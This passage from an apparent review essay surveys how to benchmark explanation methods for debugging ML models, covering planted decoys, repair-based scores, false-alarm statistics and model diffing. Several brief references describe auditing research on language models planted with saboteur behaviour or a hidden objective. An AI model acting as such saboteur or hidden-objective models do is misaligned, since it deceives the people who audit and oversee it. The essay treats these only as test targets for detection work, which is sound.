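Results are hard to compare when every team plants its own faults. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a shared collection of faulty text classifiers. Each classifier would have learned a decoy, a misleading clue that researchers had put into its training data.

A decoy must be natural and adoptable, meaning that the model can learn it easily and gains enough by using it. An earlier study added the word "text" at random places in positive film reviews and "video" in negative ones, but people can spot the resulting ungrammatical sentences without the help of an explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead removed every negative review that contained "movie", so the word appeared only in positive reviews and each remaining review was still normal English.

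The tester must then check that the model has learned the decoy by comparing it with a model trained on the original data. On test reviews containing "movie", the faulty model's accuracy was 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the decoy. Someone reading explanations of randomly chosen reviews would need to read about 90 to have a 95% chance of seeing one with the decoy. Idahl and colleagues therefore want tests to measure how quickly people find a fault, rather than show them only inputs that contain it.

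The paper is a proposal with a small demonstration. Its decoys cover only models that give the right answer for the wrong reason, so the collection would not test whether a method also finds wrong labels or faulty code. The models trained on the original data could both verify the decoys and serve as clean controls.

### Scoring an explanation by the repair

A test can also measure whether an explanation helps someone fix the fault. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (August 2026), Rachum, Amitai and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They have described the design but not yet reported results.

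The researchers plan to break the learning program in a known way and ask a coder to repair it with the help of one explanation method. One program searches a grid for treasure but gives too little weight to future rewards, so it settles for small treasures nearby. Another controls the cooling in a data centre and has a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. The coder can use the explanation method repeatedly to test different ideas. The score is

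$$\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where the three values of $P$ are the program's performance after the repair, before the repair, and without the fault. The main score is limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the broken program earns 20 points, the clean one 100 and the repaired one 60, the score is 0.5.

Each method's result is its improvement over the score of a coder who has no explanation method. If that coder scores 0.4 in the example, the explanation's result is only 0.1. Another group of coders receives a plain description of the fault, and their scores show how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair. Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to something true that did not cause the problem.

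The coder will be a language model, which makes it affordable to repeat each combination of fault and method at least six times. This is also realistic, because language models now do much of the debugging of code. But the results may not apply to people. Rachum and colleagues argue that an explanation that doesn't help a language model is unlikely to help a person. That seems doubtful for heat maps and video clips, which were designed for people to view. In an earlier study they cite, pictures showing how a game-playing program would react to altered scenes helped raise the share of non-experts who identified its flaw from 57% to 90%. The team plans to compare the language model's judgements with those of about 12 people, and to treat the benchmark as a preliminary filter until then.

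The language model may also have learned common faults from its training data and recognise them without using the explanation. The group without explanations shows some of this effect, and the researchers may add unfamiliar combinations of faults. Every program the coder receives will be broken, so the benchmark won't measure false alarms.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a tool flags 80% of faulty models and 20% of clean ones, and a company uses it on 1,000 models, of which 5% are faulty. The tool flags 40 of the 50 faulty models and 190 of the 950 clean ones. The share of alarms that are right is

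$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} = \frac{40}{230} \approx 17\%$$

If half the models were faulty, as in the missing-values test, 80% of the same tool's alarms would be right. A test with an unrealistically high share of faulty models can therefore make a tool look much more reliable than it would be in practice.

A tool may still be worth using even if only 17% of its alarms are correct. If checking an alarm only takes pasting a tag onto a few images, the company can find 40 of its 50 faulty models by checking 230 models instead of 1,000. If each check takes an expert a week, the company would need a tool with fewer false alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the tool could flag only about 4% of clean models.

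Showing that a tool is this good takes many clean models. Even if it raised no false alarms, testers would need about 70 clean models to be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 4.2%. The audit of three saboteurs and two benign models correctly cleared both benign ones, but that result alone is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

### What a test of general discovery needs

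A test of whether a method can find many types of fault, including unsuspected ones, should meet six requirements:

1. **Fault types that the tool's designers have not seen.** Otherwise the tool may only recognise faults it was built or trained to find. New examples of a familiar fault are not enough.
2. **Clean controls.** Without them, a tool that reports a fault in every model would get a perfect score.
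3. **Natural as well as planted faults.** Planted faults come with a known answer, but they may be easier to find than natural ones.
4. **A baseline without explanations.** People may find the fault anyway, as many of the students in the wolf study did. Rachum and colleagues cite a benchmark called ALMANACS, in which no explanation method did better than having no explanation.
5. **Equal effort.** An auditor with more time, more queries or a stronger assistant may find more faults whatever the tool. Rachum and colleagues also cite Pando, a benchmark in which most white-box methods failed to beat prompting with the same budget.
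6. **Judging rules fixed in advance.** Once people know the fault, they can easily read it into a vague report. Liu and Yang's fixed threshold rejected most of the language model's checkable reports, and a more forgiving rule chosen afterwards would have hidden this.

The table applies these requirements to five existing tests and the planned benchmark.

| Requirement | Adebayo's 2022 user study | SimEvals, missing values | AuditBench | Liu and Yang's stroke models | Johnson's study of error clusters | EvalXRL, as planned |
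|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen fault types | Yes, for uninformed participants | No | Partly; some models used for tuning | No; the reply format listed the types | Yes | Partly; may add new combinations |
| Clean controls | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only to scale the score |
| Natural faults | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| No-explanation baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; compared with a specialised script | Yes, random errors | Yes |
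| Equal effort | Same rating task | Same number of examples | Fixed budget | No | Same number of images | Fixed budget |
| Fixed judging rules | Rating scale, not a diagnosis | Yes | Yes, applied by a language model | Yes | Numerical threshold | Yes |

No test meets all six requirements. The requirement most often missed is including natural faults, which is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary model. Johnson and colleagues avoided the need for a list by testing each reported fault on new images. Their approach measures how many of the reported faults are real but not how many the method missed, so a good test would also need planted faults.

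The same uncertainty affects clean controls. A model without the planted fault may still have others, as some of the reports on Liu and Yang's "clean" models suggest. Testers should therefore check whether a fault reported in a control is real before they count it as a false alarm.

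## What would have to change in the design of explanation methods?

To test an explanation method, researchers need to know what a correct explanation would look like, and the inventors of many methods never defined one. Haufe and colleagues give LIME as an example. Its inventors specified how to compute a score for each feature but not which features a correct explanation should highlight, so in effect the algorithm became the definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues call this algorithm-first development. They want researchers to start from the user's problem instead, in six steps:

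1. Find out what information users and other affected people need in a particular use.
2. Turn those needs into formal problems and requirements.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test the methods on data for which the right explanation is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Users can need very different things from an explanation. A regulator may ask whether an applicant's sex unduly affects a hiring model, while a physician may ask whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance. A developer may only want to know which inputs the model ignores so she can remove them. Haufe and colleagues say no single explanation can answer all three questions.

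Stating a problem formally can also show that it is harder than it seemed. Haufe and colleagues cite research on recourse, which looks for the smallest real-world change that would reverse a decision. Writing this as an optimisation problem let researchers prove that solving it generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal relationships behind the data. They then developed methods that need less causal knowledge. But there is no formal proof that a formal problem matches what the user wanted, so Haufe and colleagues recommend that people from several disciplines agree on the formal problem.

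In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) argue that a method may serve many purposes, but its inventors should show that it serves at least one. The purpose determines the test, so a method meant for debugging should be tested on whether it helps developers debug. Purposes can conflict even within one family of methods. A counterfactual showing that a rejected loan applicant would have been approved if she were younger doesn't help her decide what to do next, but it would help her contest the decision as age discrimination.

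### Foundations first or more methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues think that research on explanations has produced too many methods and too few definitions. They had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 77% as mainly proposing a new method, while only 11% contained a formal definition of what the explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. (The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so these figures are rough.) They propose a checklist for future papers:

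1. Does the paper define precisely what the explanation is for and who will use it?
2. Could an experiment refute the paper's main claim?
3. Does the paper test whether the explanations are faithful to the model, in a way that suits their purpose?
4. Does it describe a concrete real-world use?
5. Does it test the method in that setting, with people?

Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that existing methods are too flawed to build on, so researchers should look for better ones. They reply that foundations include goals and tests for future methods as well as theorems about current ones. The second is that quick experiments help practitioners sooner. They reply that shared principles prevent wasted work in the long run. The third is that in deep learning, useful methods came before the theory. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, predictive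 performance, which explanation research lacks.

That last answer is convincing for explanation in general but less so for fault finding, where researchers can measure progress with planted faults and clean controls. Despite its weaknesses, AuditBench showed that honesty steering made an auditing agent less successful, without requiring an agreed definition of explanation.

Biecek and Samek want more methods that explain models to engineers. They call explanations for engineers RED XAI (XAI is short for explainable AI) and explanations for the people a decision affects BLUE XAI, and they consider RED XAI neglected. Engineers need an "explorer mindset" because they often don't know what they will find, so no fixed set of explanations will be enough for them. Biecek and Samek also want developers to automate more checks and combine the results of different methods.

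Since Moshkovitz and colleagues do not call for a pause on new methods, the two groups differ mainly in their priorities. They disagree more sharply about user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues regard tests with people in the intended setting as perhaps the strongest evidence that an explanation is useful. Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers who expect studies with a wide range of users make it hard to publish tools for experts. In fault finding, the intended users are engineers and auditors, so a study that counts the real faults they find should satisfy both groups.

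### Causal models and testable claims

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, proposes the true causal model of a system as the one foundation for all explanations. He argues that a correct explanation exists and comes from this model. A structural causal model lists the system's variables, gives an equation for how each one depends on its causes, and assigns probabilities to outside influences. Karimi sorts the purposes of explanation into six questions, such as what factors generate the data and why a decision would differ if the input had been different. He proves that the true causal model is sufficient and necessary to answer all six exactly.

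The proof of necessity is weaker than it sounds, because Karimi assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that a wrong model must get a question wrong. He presents the result as an ideal to approximate, and acknowledges that hidden common causes can cause errors when an algorithm learns causal relationships from data, that several causal structures can fit the same data, and that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. He also concedes that explanations based on correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

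Much of the search for faults doesn't require causal knowledge of the world. To confirm that a model relies on a hospital tag, an engineer can paste the tag onto X-rays and see whether the output changes. This causal experiment is on the model, so it doesn't require a causal model of arthritis. She needs causal knowledge of the world later, to decide whether the model's reliance on the tag is legitimate and whether it will hold at other hospitals.

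In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) focus more on the claims people make from explanations than on how the methods work. They argue that explanations could be used to evaluate models, alongside test scores, if these claims met scientific standards. When engineers already know about a fault, a claim about its cause should be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove it wrong. When the output looks acceptable but the reasoning may be flawed, the claim should be reproducible on other kinds of input. When nobody suspects a fault, the claim should predict where the model will fail.

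Their main example is a translation model that makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to male doctors could represent either "doctor" or "male". The model is biased in the first case but not necessarily in the second, and only sentences that separate the two ideas can show which case is true. They then imagine that nobody has ever thought of gender bias in translation. Researchers might still notice that the model's internal representations of profession and gender are entangled, predict mistakes on sentences about female doctors, and write such sentences to check.

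That would be discovering an unsuspected fault, but it is a thought experiment. Lee, Liu and colleagues also judged sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention maps, and probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) against their three standards. They concluded that none of these four families of methods meets all three standards, and that attention maps meet none.

### Discovery as a stated purpose

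An exploratory tool can satisfy Freiesleben and König's rule, because finding unsuspected faults is a purpose. The second of Haufe and colleagues' steps is harder to satisfy. Nobody has a complete list of a model's faults, so "What is wrong with this model?" is much harder to formalise than "How much does the output change when the tag disappears?", which is a formal problem with a right answer for every model.

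A designer could instead define success over many models, which avoids having to say what a correct explanation is. For example, the tool might have to report a real fault among its first ten findings in at least 80% of faulty models, and report nothing in at least 90% of clean ones. The claim that a tool meets this requirement is falsifiable. But the result would depend on which faulty models the testers used, so someone would have to choose a representative set of faults, and no proof can show that the test models resemble the ones an engineer will meet.

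The positions conflict if every method must have the same property. Requiring the statistical association property, for example, would rule out gradients, even though they can reveal a harmful dependence on a suppressor variable. An engineer can accept false leads from a tool that suggests where to look, as long as she doesn't treat its suggestions as a diagnosis.

### Proposing faults and verifying them

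Designers could therefore separate the part of a tool that proposes faults from the part that verifies them, as *UNMASK* does for cues in text. The proposer should miss as few faults as possible, and it can often be wrong if checking its proposals takes little effort. The verifier has to give a clear answer, and it should test on new inputs, because the examples that suggested a pattern will usually seem to confirm it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which looks for differences between language models of different designs, similarly describes its method as a way to uncover potential "unknown unknowns", which then need rigorous validation.

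The main drawback is that each kind of fault has to be verified differently. Pasting a tag onto an X-ray takes minutes, but no equally simple edit can confirm that a group of patients is missing from the training data or that a chatbot has a hidden objective. Even a proposer that covers every type of fault would need purpose-specific tests.

### Using the training data

The same weight can cancel noise if two features are correlated or add separate evidence about the target if they are independent. Haufe and colleagues point out that no method can tell which it is doing by examining only the model, even a simple model usually considered interpretable.

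A fault-finding tool could therefore report, for each feature, whether the model's output depends on it and whether it is associated with the target in the training data. Each combination of results suggests a different next step.

| | Associated with the target | Not associated with the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Output depends on the feature** | Genuine sign or spurious correlation: ask an expert | Suppressor, or a feature that matters only in combination: check whether the relationship will last |
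| **Output does not depend on it** | Possible shortcut that this model ignores but another might learn | No sign of a fault |

Freiesleben and König give another reason to use the training data. Many methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, query the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. Models that fit the training data equally well and have similar test scores can give different outputs for such inputs. Freiesleben and König accept that these queries can help with debugging, but they find the results very hard to interpret. A tool with access to the training data could at least warn the user which of its queries were unusual.

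Outside auditors often don't have the training data, and the data can have the same fault as the model. For example, a hospital tag that coincides with the diagnosis would appear in the top left cell of the table, along with narrowed joints.

### Comparing with a reference model

Explanation methods can produce plausible findings even on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists such results and adds its own example, in which a probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success, although the model had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to social emotions, because the analysis did not correct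 for the number of areas it tested.

The paper proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and testing whether the finding is stronger in the real network. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. It catches errors that an ordinary significance test misses, because an effect can be large relative to chance but no larger than in a random network.

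A random copy is easy to make, but it isn't the best reference for finding faults, because the engineer needs to know how her model differs from a normal trained one. Crosscoders are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once to separate the features they share from those only one has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of its feature list for differences between the two models. In tests on ten language models with behaviours planted by additional training, it found a relevant feature in all ten, while an earlier method called DSF found one in six. A feature counted as a success only if it passed a causal check, in which the researchers used it to steer the model.

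These are the developers' own results, and behaviours planted by narrow training may be unusually easy to find. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that using a language model to describe the differences between models worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and tended to find more abstract differences. So comparing models may matter more than which explanation method is used to compare them.

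Comparing a model with a reference model can also miss a fault. Biecek and Samek recommend comparing several models that are equally accurate but behave differently, or a new model with the one it will replace. But if both models learned from the same tagged X-rays, both will rely on the tag and the comparison will show no difference. A model trained at another hospital would be a more useful reference, though it would also differ in many harmless ways that someone would have to rule out.

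### Choosing inputs and ranking findings

A tool could also do more to choose which inputs it explains. Suppose ten hospitals supply the X-rays, and one small hospital supplies only 2% of them but puts a tag on half of its images. The tag therefore appears in 1% of all images, so 50 random images again have about a 39% chance of including it. If the tool instead takes five images from each hospital, the chance is

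$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

and the engineer still looks at only 50 images. She doesn't need to suspect the tag, but she does need a record of which hospital each image came from. Without one, the tool could sample from clusters of images that the model represents similarly, although a small tag may not produce its own cluster. Deliberate sampling also distorts how common a problem appears, so the tool would have to estimate that separately.

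Covering more cases produces more findings, and someone has to decide which to check first. Suppose that removing a scanner mark lowers the predicted risk by 30 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 12, while removing a hospital tag lowers it by 15 points, with a standard error of 2. Ranking by average effect puts the scanner mark first. But the 95% confidence intervals start at about 6.5 points for the mark and 11 for the tag, so there is better evidence that the tag has a substantial effect. A tool that ranked findings by the lower end of the interval would put the tag first. It would mostly need more computation, because it has to repeat its measurements.

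A ranking also has to account for how many people a fault affects and how badly. An average over all cases can hide a rare but serious problem, as happened with two of the three saboteur models in Anthropic's audit. A narrow interval also doesn't rule out every kind of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes random error from a deeper problem, in which several incompatible explanations fit the same model equally well. For example, repeating a measurement on male doctors cannot show whether a neuron represents "doctor" or "male".

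### Linking a finding to a repair

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 38.2% of practitioners had difficulty integrating explanations into their work. The researchers attribute this to methods that display information without making clear what anyone can do with it. They want designers to state what part of the system a user can change in response to an explanation, who is authorised to change it, and how the change will affect the rest of the system. For example, a developer might alter the training data, while a doctor might want to stop the model from using a hospital tag but have no authority to retrain it.

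Lee, Liu and colleagues describe successes such as a 2020 study of concept bottleneck models, in which predictions of knee arthritis from X-rays improved significantly when experts could correct the concepts the model had identified. But the concepts came from experts, and they don't transfer easily to other tasks. Repairs based on sparse autoencoders have been less dependable. In one case, a feature associated with refusing requests was found in text formatted as a chat but did not generalise to ordinary web text. A suggested repair should therefore come with a test on inputs different from those that led to it.

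A tool designed around repairs may leave out faults that nobody knows how to fix. If children are missing from the training data, no change to the model's features will supply them, and the only useful suggestion is to collect more data.

### One broad method or ten detectors

Instead of one method that looks for everything, a company could run a set of detectors, each designed for one type of fault. Specialised tools can be very accurate within their range, like the audit script that found every flaw planted in Liu and Yang's stroke models. But their false alarms add up. If ten independent detectors each flag 5% of clean models, the chance that at least one of them flags a given clean model is

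$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The usual correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. If ten independent detectors each flag 0.5% of clean models, together they flag about 4.9%. The correction also works if the detectors are not independent, since their combined rate cannot exceed the sum of the individual rates.

A stricter threshold also misses more faults. Suppose each detector's scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for clean models. A threshold of 1.64 then flags 5% of clean models. If a fault raises the average score to 2.49, the detector finds it 80% of the time. A threshold of 2.58 flags only 0.5% of clean models, but the detector then finds the fault only 46% of the time. If the score is an average of many measurements, the company could restore the 80% rate by taking nearly twice as many.

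A broad method has the same problem on a larger scale. The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used had about 61,500 features. Testing each one at the 5% level would produce about 3,000 false findings in a clean model. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% would require a threshold of about 4.8, and a single test would then find the fault in the example only 1% of the time. Restoring the 80% rate would take about five times as many measurements as a single detector needs at a 5% false-alarm rate, even though the company would be testing 61,500 times as many possibilities. This suggests that breadth alone doesn't make a search hopeless, although the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the scores are exactly normal even at the extremes and that one feature corresponds to the fault.

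The company could also keep the lenient thresholds and verify each finding on fresh data. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 models, 50 of which have a fault that one of the ten detectors covers. The figures are for a check that confirms 95% of real faults and 5% of false alarms.

| Approach | Clean models flagged, of 950 | Faulty models correctly diagnosed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms per detector | 381 | 40 |
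| 0.5% false alarms per detector | 46 | 23 |
| 5% per detector, then a check of each finding | 23 | 38 |

Checking the findings gives fewer false alarms and far fewer missed faults than the strict thresholds, but the company has to run about 540 checks. The ten detectors would also miss any fault outside their ten types, whatever their thresholds. A broad method could add its own suggestions to the list if someone could devise a check for them.
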